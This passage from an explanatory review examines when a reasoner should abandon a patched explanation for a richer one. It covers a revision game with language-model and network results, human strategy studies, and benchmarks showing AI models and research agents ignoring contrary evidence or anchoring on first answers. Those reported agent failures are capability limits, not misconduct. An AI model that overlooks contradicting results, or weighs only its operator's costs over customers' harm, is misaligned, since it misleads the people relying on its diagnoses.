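| 365 | 0.12 |

With ten days left, the audit would break even only if the assistant were certain that the cause was missing. With a year left, a company in which 15% of past faults had a cause missing from the engineers' first list should order the audit straight away, before any anomaly has counted against the diagnosis. Similarly, when each round of the game deducted 0.0125 points, the smallest deduction Li and colleagues tried in full games, the best policy they could compute expanded in 98% of games that contained only noise, usually in the first round. When each round deducted 0.4 points, it never expanded in such games.

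The formula leaves out the risk that the search fails, which matters a great deal outside the game. Expanding in the game always makes the true rule available, but an audit can miss the cause. If the probability that a cause is missing is 0.7 and the audit would find it only half the time, the company needs 36 days to recover the cost instead of 15.

### Why the more probable explanation may not be worth its price

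The formula compares expanding with never expanding, but the learner can also patch. Once it has patched the anomalies it has seen, it predicts them nearly as well as an interval rule would, but the interval rule does better at positions the learner has not yet seen. Let n be the number of positions that the interval rule predicts and no patch covers, and let g be the average loss per round from each one. Expanding beats patching when n × g × H exceeds the difference between the two penalties.

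The learner's best action depends on more than what it should believe. Each position has only a 6% chance of being an exception, so exceptions quickly become an improbable explanation. When one position at the top of the range is repeatedly anomalous, an interval is about four times as probable as an exception. When two are, an interval is about 60 times as probable as a pair of exceptions, so the learner is already almost certain. But with 20 rounds left and a patch price of 0.5, expanding is then the best choice only if its price is at most about 4.5. With five such positions, that limit rises to about 11.7.

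The extra anomalies make expanding more valuable mainly because they imply a larger region where the threshold rule fails. In another set of histories, the learner always saw two anomalous positions, but the distance between them varied. The acceptable price difference per round rose from 0.14 when the region covered two positions to 0.68 when it covered five. Seeing the same anomaly a third time made almost no difference. Lakatos asked whether a change to a theory predicts new facts, and here the learner gains such predictions by expanding.

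Surprise is an even poorer guide to the decision. In a second artificial world, three patterns deviated from the current rule by the same total amount. The most surprising single observation was a large deviation that never recurred, yet the best response was to ignore it, whatever the penalty for revision. A patch was best for a deviation that recurred at one position, and expansion was best for smaller deviations that followed a common pattern.

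### One history, several right answers

In the history in which two labels at position 15 break a threshold at 4, the interval reading has a probability of 0.71 and the exception reading 0.21. Suppose expanding costs 4 points, a patch costs 0.5 and 30 rounds remain. The game announces position 16, where the two readings disagree. The expected final scores, after subtracting prices, are:

| Action | Expected score |
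|---|---|
| Carry on | −15.62 |
| Expand now | −13.32 |
| Patch position 15 now | −12.86 |
| Wait for the label at 16, then choose | −12.53 |

Expanding would improve the predictions by about 3 points more than patching, but its penalty is 3.5 points larger. So waiting is the best choice, and patching now is better than expanding now, even though the interval is more than three times as probable as the exception.

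The value of waiting comes from being able to choose differently depending on what the label turns out to be. If v(a, Y) is the expected score of action a after label Y appears, then

value of the label = E[max over a of v(a, Y)] − max over a of E[v(a, Y)]

The first term is the average score of a learner that sees the label and then picks the best action. The second is the score of the best action chosen before seeing the label. Here the difference is 0.43 points. Waiting lowers the score by 0.1, so the learner still gains 0.33 points.

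If the game announces position 2 instead, both readings predict the same label, so seeing it cannot change the choice. Waiting then gains nothing, and the best action is to expand immediately. Patching is no longer the best action because every predictor sees the announced label before scoring begins, so a different announcement changes the value of each action. With position 16 announced, raising the penalty for expanding from 0.5 to 16 changes the best action from expanding to waiting and then to patching. With only five rounds left, the learner should patch. A reasoner that considered only the evidence would choose the same action in all these cases.

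A good policy can therefore leave a wrong explanation in place. At the default settings, the reference policy expanded in 75% of the games where the true rule was an interval, typically five rounds after the first observation that could separate an interval from a threshold. When the interval differed from a threshold only at position 16, no observation could distinguish it from a threshold with an exception there, and the policy usually patched.

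This also limits how useful an alarm can be. Li and colleagues tested a trigger similar to the betting test. It expands whenever the evidence reaches a fixed level. Over 120 combinations of prices and game lengths, it scored 1.19 points per game below the reference policy, barely better than never revising, which scored 1.29 below. Adjusting the level for each combination reduced the shortfall to 0.42. A fixed trigger based on surprise did worse than never revising, with a shortfall of 2.31. The betting test limits false alarms, but it doesn't account for the price of acting on an alarm.

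### What small networks learned

The researchers then trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to choose among carrying on, patching and expanding. Some learned to copy the reference policy, and others learned only from the final score. Both groups came within 0.04 to 0.09 points per game of the reference policy. They also gave the price and the number of rounds left nearly the right weight, within the range of prices used in training. Training on the score alone included no correct choices or calculated probabilities, so neither is necessary for learning when to expand.

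The networks were less good at learning when to patch an explanation or wait for more evidence. In games with real exceptions, the reference policy patched without expanding 41% of the time, but the networks trained only on the score did so 9% of the time. None of the networks reliably learned to wait when the next observation would be informative. At prices outside the training range, they responded to price about half as strongly as they should have.

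A learner might revise late because it requires too much evidence or because it started with too low a probability for the richer rule. To examine these two causes, researchers in a separate experiment took small networks that only predicted labels and trained them further on games without intervals. The probability that the networks' predictions implied for an interval fell from 0.25 to about 1 in 25 million. When intervals came back, the predictions shifted about seven rounds late, no later than those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same low starting probability. A few hundred steps of training on the original mixture restored the earlier behaviour. Slow revision alone therefore doesn't show that a system requires too much evidence, because its past experience may have given it little reason to expect the new explanation.

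### What language models did

Li and colleagues gave the same decision to 13 language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo 3, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 families. Several were snapshots of one model at different stages of training, so the 13 tests are not independent. The prompt explained the game, and the researchers read each model's choice from the probabilities it assigned to the four action words. They used three versions of the prompt, each leaving less for the model to work out than the last.

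| Information in the prompt | Choices without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Observations, prices, rounds left and next position | Hardly depended on the observations |
| The same, plus a summary of the failed predictions | Still did not favour expanding where it would help |
| The same, plus the expected gain per round from expanding | Followed the gain in 11 models, which largely ignored the price and the rounds left |

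The other two models, both trained to reason, chose to expand almost regardless of the numbers when they had to answer without reasoning.

To find out whether the evidence had affected the models, the researchers replaced the request for a decision with a question about the label at an unseen position, at points where the reference policy would expand. At 53% to 65% of these points, the models' predictions had moved at least half as far towards the interval rule as they would under an exact calculation. But in ten of the 13 models, expanding was never the preferred action where the predictions had moved. In the other three, it was preferred about half the time, whether or not the predictions had moved.

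Two further measurements count against the idea that the models recognized the interval but failed to act on it. The first used pairs of histories that every threshold rule fits equally well, but an interval explains the anomalies in only one history of each pair. With three anomalous positions, the language models' predictions differed between the two histories by only 0.09 to 0.43 times as much as an ideal reasoner's. This ratio would exceed 0.80 for a Bayesian reasoner that gave intervals a starting probability of just 0.005, so a low starting probability does not explain the models' weak response.

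The second measurement was of where the predictions moved. Replacing a threshold with an interval changes only the labels above the interval's upper end, so an ideal reasoner's predictions shift abruptly there. The models' predictions showed no clear jump at that point and also moved at positions well below it. With only the current game in the prompt, they moved "towards the interval" in 22% to 40% of matched games that actually followed a threshold, compared with 2% for the ideal reasoner. The models responded to the conflicting evidence, but there is little sign that they attributed it to an interval.

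### Reasoning about the price

Three models then wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Qwen 3 8B reasoned until it finished, and two OLMo 3 Think models had up to 8,192 tokens. When the prompt stated the gain, all three weighed it against the price and the number of rounds left in roughly the right proportions. On a scale where 1 is the correct response relative to the gain, their sensitivity was 1.12, 0.99 and 0.85 to price, and 1.24, 0.97 and 0.74 to the number of rounds. Without reasoning, Qwen had scored 0.37 for price and −0.14 for rounds.

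The models did much worse when they had to estimate the gain themselves. Given only the history, neither OLMo model finished reasoning, and when the researchers cut them off, their answers mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the actions. Qwen usually finished, after about 14,000 tokens, but it was only 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to expand when the true rule was an interval than in matched threshold games. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 10 points would be evidence that it was using the history. In the interval games, Qwen's probability of expanding fell from 0.10 to 0.05 as the price rose from 1 to 16, while the reference policy's fell from 0.93 to 0.03. Qwen's written reasoning mostly treated the anomalies as exceptions to a single boundary, and the words "interval" and "block" appeared in fewer than 1% of cases.

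The prompt may be partly responsible. It described the full predictor only as covering every process the game could use, including some that no single boundary describes, whereas the reference policy used all four processes and their frequencies. In a control, the researchers described the processes in full, and Qwen's probability of expanding rose from 0.015 to 0.712 in games with only noise. It rose just as much in threshold games as in interval games, so the fuller description made Qwen more likely to expand but no more selective. They ran this control only with reasoning turned off. With reasoning turned on, a model given the full description might estimate the value of expanding better. Testing this would be more informative than another run with the vague description.

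The work is a preprint, and the world it describes is tiny, with 16 positions, two labels and one richer family of rules. The game also states the price of expanding and the number of rounds, which an assistant in a company would have to estimate. Five models with 32 billion parameters made the same basic mistake without reasoning, but they are far smaller than today's leading systems, and results from larger models on other tasks may not apply here. The result about reasoning from the history alone comes from one model. The arithmetic of the decision is more reliable because it does not depend on how any language model behaves. In two other artificial worlds, the simple comparison between patching and expanding also predicted the acceptable price well in most cases.

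### When people try a new strategy

People face a similar choice when a way of acting stops working. Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, had 22 people respond to three digits by pressing one of four buttons. For each digit, one button was rewarded 90% of the time and the others 10%. The correct buttons changed without warning every 36 to 54 trials. In one session every set of correct buttons was new, and in the other the same three sets recurred.

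Participants adapted faster when old sets returned, so they had stored whole strategies and could retrieve them. In the model that best matched their choices, a person keeps track of three or four strategies and estimates how likely each is to fit the current situation. If one is more likely to fit than not, they use it. If none is, they create a new strategy, partly by recombining old ones, and try it out. They keep the new strategy if it proves reliable, but drop it if an older one does so first. A rival model fitted less well. In that model, people start a new strategy only when every existing one does worse than chance, and then keep it automatically.

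To judge that no known strategy fits, the person needs some idea of what an unknown situation would produce. The catch-all poses the same difficulty. Koechlin (2014), in *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making*, proposes that the brain treats all outcomes of an unknown situation as equally likely. He argues that the ideal method is infeasible because it would require tracking every strategy ever learned and reconsidering past decisions whenever new information arrived.

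The rule for creating a strategy amounts to a fixed threshold of one half, regardless of how much the learner must give up to search or how much time is left to benefit. By the standard of the Structural Revision Environment, keeping the threshold fixed is a mistake whenever these factors change. But the button experiments never varied how much participants had to give up or told them how long a set of buttons would last, so they cannot show whether people ignore these factors. A fixed threshold may work well enough when trying something new takes a few unrewarded presses and the old strategy remains available. In Li and colleagues' game, by contrast, the learner must give up the full amount at once and can't get it back.

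No single degree of readiness to accept new strategies was best for everyone, either. In this experiment and a second one with 49 people, about a third of the participants could not recall the returning sets afterwards. Collins and Koechlin found that these participants accepted new strategies more readily than the others. In the second experiment, they adapted faster than the others when the correct buttons were new, but more slowly when old ones returned.

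### When the price is set too high

A reasoner can apply the formula correctly and still search too rarely because it has entered the wrong values. H is the easiest to get wrong. An assistant that expects to work on the website for ten days might count only those days and conclude that even certainty would not justify a $10,000 audit. If the company then signs a three-year hosting contract because of the overload diagnosis, the relevant period is about 1,095 days, and a probability of 0.10 is enough to justify the audit. H should cover the whole period in which the explanation has consequences, which may be much longer than the assistant's task.

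Δ is also misleading when harm accumulates. Suppose each slow day drives away customers who would have brought in $100 a day for as long as the website existed. The loss is $100 on the first day, $200 on the second and $300 on the third, and the total over 30 days is $46,500. Multiplying the first day's loss by 30 gives only $3,000, far too little to justify the audit. The reasoner therefore has to add up each day's expected loss instead of projecting the current one forward.

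The game also assumes that the learner's choice has no effect on what it observes later. In practice, a wrong explanation can keep the learner from collecting the evidence against it. An assistant that believes overload is the cause will collect data on traffic and server load, and may never record how long the recommendation server takes to respond. Waiting for more evidence then looks more valuable than it is, because no one will make the informative observation without looking for it.

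The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. If the assistant's operator pays for the computing time a search uses but the company's customers bear the harm of a wrong diagnosis, a calculation based on the operator's costs will favour patching. The formula includes only future gains and losses, so work already done because of the old explanation should not count. For example, money already spent on unnecessary servers is no reason to keep believing that the website needed them.

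If a wrong explanation could cost $100,000 a day, a probability of about 0.004 would justify the audit with 30 days left. Few reasoners can estimate the chance of an unknown cause that precisely, and someone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify any search. Making the search cheaper often helps more. Switching off each outside service for a few minutes at 4 a.m. might cost $50 and require no further monitoring. With ten days left and $1,000 a day at stake, even a 1% chance of revealing the cause makes that worth doing.

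## Do AI systems notice when results contradict their hypothesis?

Language models often notice when a result conflicts with their hypothesis. They are worse at working out what the conflict means, and some rarely look for conflicting results. Their performance depends heavily on how much a test leaves to them. In the easiest tests, researchers supply every hypothesis and the model only has to weigh them. In the hardest, an AI agent has to form a hypothesis, design the experiments and decide whether a result counts against it. Performance also depends on the age of the model, and the most widely quoted figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025.

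### When researchers supply the hypotheses

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether language models can apply Bayes' theorem to evidence in their prompt. In its ProteinWorld game, a model chooses experiments to find out which class a protein belongs to. A program invents new classes, properties and experiments for each game, so the model can't rely on what it learned about proteins in training. The researchers fix the starting probability of each class, and the model states a new probability for every class after each result.

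They then compare the model's probabilities q with the exact ones p, using a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(h) × ln[p(h) / q(h)]

This measure penalizes a model most for ruling out a hypothesis that is still possible. Suppose a class has an exact probability of 0.3 but the model rules it out, which the researchers score as a probability of one in a million. That class alone adds about 3.8 to the total. If the model instead gives a probability of 0.3 to a class that the evidence has eliminated, and divides the remaining 0.7 correctly among the other classes, the total is about 0.36.

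In the ProteinWorld game, models generally violated Bayes' theorem when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, computed the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten results. In a harder version with no exact formula, models that could also write and run code came close to the right answer. Older findings that language models cannot do this arithmetic are probably out of date for reasoning models. But the game's list of classes always includes the true one, so it cannot show whether a model would notice that the right hypothesis was missing.

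Real evidence rarely comes with stated probabilities. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built 96,000 training cases from published biological data. In a typical case, the hypothesis is that a drug makes a particular gene more active in one line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments, such as tests of the same drug in other cells, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the answer from an experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, which they withhold from the model.

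They measured each change of belief by its weight of evidence:

w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

In the website example, each anomaly divided the odds on overload by 4, a weight of about −6. On average, every model in the test raised its probability for a hypothesis after supporting results, lowered it after refuting results, and changed it little after inconclusive ones. The two leading models were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a current model that reads a contrary result usually registers it.

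The sizes of the updates were less accurate. The researchers measured how much the odds of being right actually changed for each unit of w, a value they called β, which is 1 for a perfectly calibrated model. If β is 0.5, an update that multiplied the odds by 4 should have multiplied them by only 2. They report that models overreacted, to different degrees, and that the order of the evidence affected their beliefs. All the models also gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism, which a biologist would consider closely related.

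Opus 5 and Sol scored no better overall than a forecaster who always answers 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Given one true and one false hypothesis, each model would still assign the higher probability to the true one about three times in four. The researchers had made half of the hypotheses true, but the standard prompt did not reveal this, and a biologist who expected most drugs not to affect most genes would also have started with low probabilities. The overall score is therefore a weaker measure of how the models handle evidence than it seems.

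Models do much worse when they have to think of the hypothesis themselves. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) combines 27 existing sets of problems that ask for an explanation. On a set of everyday stories, models averaged 84.5% when they had to pick the more plausible of two explanations and 38.2% when they had to write one. This gap somewhat exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because guessing would score 50% on the first version, and the language model that graded the written answers against a reference explanation may have rejected good alternatives.

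### Detecting a change and identifying it

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) separates detecting an anomaly from attributing it to a cause, two of the steps in noticing. Its framework, Elenchos, gives a model a known formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for describing computations), and a second version whose rules may differ. The model has to decide whether anything has changed and, if so, which rules would produce the new behaviour.

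Models often detected that the system had changed but struggled to identify what had changed. When several changes interacted, models often found only some of them. More reasoning seemed to help only modestly, though this finding is preliminary.

A simpler case shows why finding the cause of an anomaly is harder than noticing it. Suppose a calculator gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, where the usual rules give 14. That one answer proves that something has changed. But the calculator might be working from left to right or doing additions before multiplications, and both would give 20. To tell them apart, someone has to think of both possibilities and then try a calculation on which they differ, such as 2 × 3 + 4, which gives 10 from left to right and 14 with addition first.

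With only a few results, even an ideal reasoner would therefore detect more changes than it could identify, so a gap between detection and identification is not in itself evidence of a defect. The failures with several changes are more worrying, because a model that has found one of two changes should usually still have results that its answer doesn't explain. Stopping there is like patching an explanation to fit the first anomaly and never returning to the others.

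Li and colleagues found a similar gap in the much smaller models that played their threshold game. Because the gap appears in two such different tasks, either result is less likely to be an artifact of how its task was designed.

### Looking for evidence against a hypothesis

A reasoner that chooses its own tests can avoid anomalies by testing only cases it expects to fit. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the underlying rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. People tended to suspect something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and to try triples like 8, 10, 12. These fit both rules, so they could not reveal the mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts that 6 of Wason's 29 participants announced the right rule on their first attempt and 21 found it eventually. Those who tried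 more triples that conflicted with their hypothesis tended to find the rule sooner.

Psychologists called this preference confirmation bias and took it to be irrational. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that testing cases one expects to fit can be a good strategy. Whether it can expose a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. If the rule is "animals", for example:

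| Hypothesis | Relation to the rule | Test that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates | Too narrow | Something outside the hypothesis, such as a beetle |
| Living things | Too broad | Something inside the hypothesis, such as an oak |
| Things that live in the sea | Overlaps with the rule | Either kind, such as kelp or a horse |

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) contains 100 games that usually lead the player, an AI model, to a hypothesis that is too narrow. In one game, the rule is "animals", but the player sees a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, which are all vertebrates. On each turn, the player states its hypothesis and proposes three more items, and a second copy of the model judges whether they fit the rule. The player can also guess the rule, and the game ends after a correct guess or 20 turns.

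The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75% of its games, and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. The best model without built-in reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. The small GPT-5-Nano won only 12% despite its built-in reasoning. GPT-5.2-Chat expected only 27% of its tests to fit its hypothesis, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. Models that ran more of these confirming tests won fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78). Errors by the model copy that judged the tests did not explain the difference.

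The researchers designed these games so that testing outside the hypothesis helps. A model that did so out of habit would seem careful here but would do badly whenever its hypothesis was too broad. To address this, Bertolazzi and colleagues had another language model classify the relation between hypothesis and rule on every turn. For nearly all the models, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the turns, and models that ran more confirming tests refuted fewer of their own wrong hypotheses. These results support the researchers' account of the games, but they do not show that the better models can recognize which kind of test a situation requires.

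The stronger models failed in a different way. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about the words' form, such as a shared first letter, rather than their meaning. Better tests would not have been enough, because it had stopped looking for the right kind of rule. However, a lost game lasts the full 20 turns, which gives a model more chances to propose an odd rule, so these rules may result from being stuck as well as cause it.

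Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, based another benchmark on the card game Eleusis. A hidden rule determines which cards the game accepts, and the model plays cards to discover it. After each card, the model states its current hypothesis and how confident it is. A correct guess ends the round, and a wrong one loses points. The test covered 15 models or settings, with 78 rounds for each.

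All the models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their hypothesis was often right only about 20% of the time. Part of this gap arises because a model that is confident and right soon guesses and ends the round, so confident wrong hypotheses can add many more turns to the total. GPT 5.2 Pro was the best calibrated, partly because it waited an average of 4.6 turns before guessing a rule it had already found, which added correct turns to its record. Its result is still impressive, since it eventually solved 97% of rounds and made only 0.13 wrong guesses per round. Hugging Face did not analyse whether the models chose cards that would confirm their hypotheses, so the game provides no direct evidence about confirmation bias.

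### Few rivals and ready patches

An anomaly leads to a new explanation only if the reasoner can think of one. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the range of possible explanations a model covers. They chose problems for which a program can list every valid answer, such as every causal network that would produce a given set of experimental results. They asked each model for many answers and calculated three scores: validity, the share of answers that fit the observations; uniqueness, the share that do not repeat an earlier answer; and recovery, the share of all valid answers that the model found.

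As the number of valid explanations grew, the models' validity often stayed high, but their uniqueness and recovery fell because they repeated the same few valid answers instead of finding others. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and reasoning models generally did better than non-reasoning ones.

The researchers explain the pattern with a simple formula. If a model gives explanation h with probability p(h) each time, the expected number of different explanations after N independent attempts is

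E[number found] = Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ]

Suppose there are 100 valid explanations, and a model gives one of the same five 95% of the time. After 100 attempts, it will have found about 10 of them, whereas a model that sampled evenly from all 100 would have found about 63. Asking the first model again is therefore an inefficient way to find the rest.

A website assistant with the same habit might propose five versions of "too much traffic" and never suggest the recommendation server as the cause. HypoSpace does not measure how often this happens in practice, because a model can solve a real problem without listing every explanation, as long as the right one is among those it proposes. The danger is greatest for unusual causes, which are also the ones an engineer is most likely to need help with.

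AI systems seem to find it easier to patch a contradiction by adding an explanation. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) gave 13 models pairs of seemingly contradictory statements and asked for an explanation that reconciles them. For example, Cassie may hate coffee yet buy it every day because her job is to fetch it for her colleagues.

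An explanation succeeded if it did not contradict the first statement and a second language model, after reading it, judged the other statement likely to be true. On 195 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 62% of the time with or without reasoning. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, succeeded 11% of the time without reasoning and 16% with it. Success rates were lower when the reasoning was longer, but the models may have written more on harder pairs.

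These scores measure how well models produce patches when asked, not whether they would choose a patch when they could instead reject one of the statements. The London experiments on people had the same limitation. The scores also don't account for how probable the patch was beforehand. The prompt calls for a plausible explanation, but the score depends only on whether the explanation would make the second statement likely, so a far-fetched explanation can score well.

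There is some evidence about what models do unprompted. One example is Qwen 3 8B's preference for exceptions in the Structural Revision Environment. Another comes from an Eleusis game whose hidden rule was that ranks come in pairs. The game had accepted two sixes, two nines, two sevens and another nine. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly proposed that consecutive cards must match in rank, but added that suits must alternate between spades and diamonds and that each rank could appear only twice. The claim about each rank appearing only twice was already false when the model wrote it, because the game had accepted a third nine.

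Hugging Face compared the complexity of the models' hypotheses with that of the true rules. GPT-OSS-120B's typical hypothesis was about a third more complex than the true rule, while those from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2 were about as complex as the true rules. The tendency to add unnecessary conditions therefore seems to vary between models, and the stronger ones in this test mostly avoided it.

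### What research agents do with contrary results

An agent doing research has to form the hypothesis, design the tests and interpret the results. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports on the largest study of this kind, which a team including the materials scientists N. M. Anoop Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka released in April 2026. The team ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks called for an explanation, such as working out which metals are present in an unknown solution. Others, such as building a program to predict the properties of materials, mostly required the agent to follow a known procedure.

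The team used three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, with two kinds of software that connected them to laboratory tools. The choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in performance, and the choice of software accounted for 1.5%.

To study the agents' reasoning as well as their answers, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn 626 records of the agents' work, called traces, into graphs (Science News reports 619 traces). The model first read each trace in overlapping stretches of 20 messages and labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and commitments, with a supporting quotation for each. In a second pass, it linked these items, for instance connecting a test to its result, a result to the hypothesis it contradicted, or an old hypothesis to its replacement. A program then searched the graphs for patterns. For example, it counted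 evidence with no link to any later judgement or hypothesis as ignored.

| Share of traces in which the agent... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored evidence at least once | 81% | 77% | 35% | 68% |
| never updated its hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% | 71% |
| revised its hypothesis after refuting evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% | 26% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% | not given |

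Science News writes that the agents successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output "only 26 percent of the time". The researchers calculated this figure as a share of all annotated traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's first idea. It is easy to misread as the rate among cases in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis.

The table allows a rough estimate of how often agents revised their hypothesis when evidence contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after refuting evidence in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. If no trace contained both, it revised in 41 of every 64 traces with a recorded contradiction, or 64%. If some traces contained both, the share is higher. The same calculation gives at least 47% for GPT-4o and at least 62% for GPT-OSS-120B. These estimates cover only the contradictions recorded by the annotating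 model, which was told to mark only what the text explicitly supported. An agent that overlooked a contradiction may have written nothing for that model to mark, so the true rates could be lower.

The table in the study's appendix gives the revision rates above, but the accompanying text gives 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o. Only the table is consistent with the overall figure of 26%.

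The other two headline figures need similar care. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to update it, so the 71% of traces without an update include successes. The share of wrong first hypotheses that agents later corrected would be more informative. A trace counts as ignoring evidence if even one result goes unused, including a redundant one, so an agent that runs more tests has more chances to be counted. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to call its tools more often, also had the highest rate of ignored evidence.

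Three experts validated the annotation by reviewing 25 traces. They agreed with 95.7% of the language model's labels and links, and with one another on 92.6%. High agreement was easy to reach because the experts approved almost everything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.067 between the experts, though it is known to be unreliable when nearly all answers are the same. More importantly, reviewers of existing links notice wrong ones more easily than missing ones, and "ignored evidence" consists of missing links. If an agent used a result more than 20 messages after obtaining it, the annotating model may never have received the result and its later use together.

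The researchers also restarted agents partway through earlier runs. When the task required an explanation, starting from the first one or two steps of a successful run hardly helped, and agents that started near the end of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time. When the task was to build a prediction program, agents that continued a failed run still succeeded at least 40% of the time. The researchers conclude that mistaken reasoning anchors an agent, as expected of a system that computes each word from the preceding text. But agents that resume just before the end may also have little chance to do anything except answer.

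The data support the claim that these agents often failed to make full use of their results, but not Krishnan's stronger claim to Science News that the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when evidence clearly shows a line of investigation to be wrong. Agents also seem to be improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its hypothesis after refuting evidence about twice as often as GPT-4o, which is roughly a year older. Both are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the overall averages are a poor guide to what a current agent would do.

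### Evidence that arrives in pieces

Salimi and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on a task where revision should be easy to see. The model has to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns, starting with the group's profile and motives and continuing with its techniques and past attacks. It names a group after each turn.

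In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. Only 7 runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and 2 went from correct to wrong. Gemini-3.8-Flash improved from 40% correct after the first turn to 44% after the last, GPT-5.6-Luna improved from 24% to 30%, and the other six models did not improve. Changing answers more often did not help. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed its answer in 48% of its runs and never named the right group.

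Most of the final answers were wrong, so the models' consistency rarely meant that they had been right from the start. The researchers conclude that the models fixed on their first explanation and did not update it. But the later evidence may have done little to distinguish between groups, since many attackers use the same techniques. A model may also never have considered the right group, and so had no better answer to switch to. Showing the same models all the evidence at once would help to separate these possibilities. If they then did much better, the likely cause of their errors would be their earlier answers, which each model had seen along with the evidence.

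A separate analysis found that when a model's written reasoning ended in a wrong answer, it contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, before the model had settled on an explanation. Around the midpoint, it also contained more backtracking and expressions of doubt, so signs of reconsidering did not mean that a model was correcting itself. A language model made these classifications, and the researchers checked only samples of its work.

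The cyberattack results are not conclusive about the newest systems. To save money, the researchers ran each case only once per model and turned off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning made the difference between violating Bayes' theorem and applying it exactly. Reasoning might also help a model reconsider its first answer, but realizing that the right name is missing from a list is much harder than applying the theorem to a list of protein classes.

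## What do AI systems do when their picture of the situation is wrong?

Suppose an engineer mistakenly connects the website assistant to a test copy of the website. The assistant takes the copy for the real site and repairs its login service. When customers keep complaining, it concludes that their browsers have stored the old, slow pages. Its diagnosis of the login service may be good, but its framing is wrong. A framing is a system's overall picture of its situation, including the date, the task, and whether the setting is real. Framing errors are hard to correct because the system uses the framing to interpret every later observation, including those that conflict with it.

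The best controlled evidence is about a mild form of this error, in which a model makes assumptions about what a user wants before the user has finished explaining.

### Answering before the user has finished

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the complete instructions for 600 tasks into pieces. In one original task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and each later message adds one fact. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will answer three hours, assuming nothing melts. When a later message mentions the melting, the model has to change its answer to five hours.

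A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per message. The researchers did not warn the tested model that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so a model could make several attempts. The tasks included writing code, querying databases, calling software tools and solving arithmetic problems. The researchers tested 15 models, running each task ten times in each setting, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

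On average, models scored 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the rest. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

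The models lost consistency more than ability. Scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of this to early commitment. In the code and arithmetic tasks, models scored 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. In three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to the complete instruction, but answers grew with each further attempt. This suggests that models were patching their earlier attempts when they should have started again. However, the timing comparison is not an experiment, and the problems that models answered early may differ from the others.

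In a further test, the simulated user repeated every piece of the instruction in one message at the end of the conversation. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored when it received the complete instruction at the start. The last message contained everything the model needed, so something earlier in the conversation must have lowered its score.

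### How much do a model's own words mislead it?

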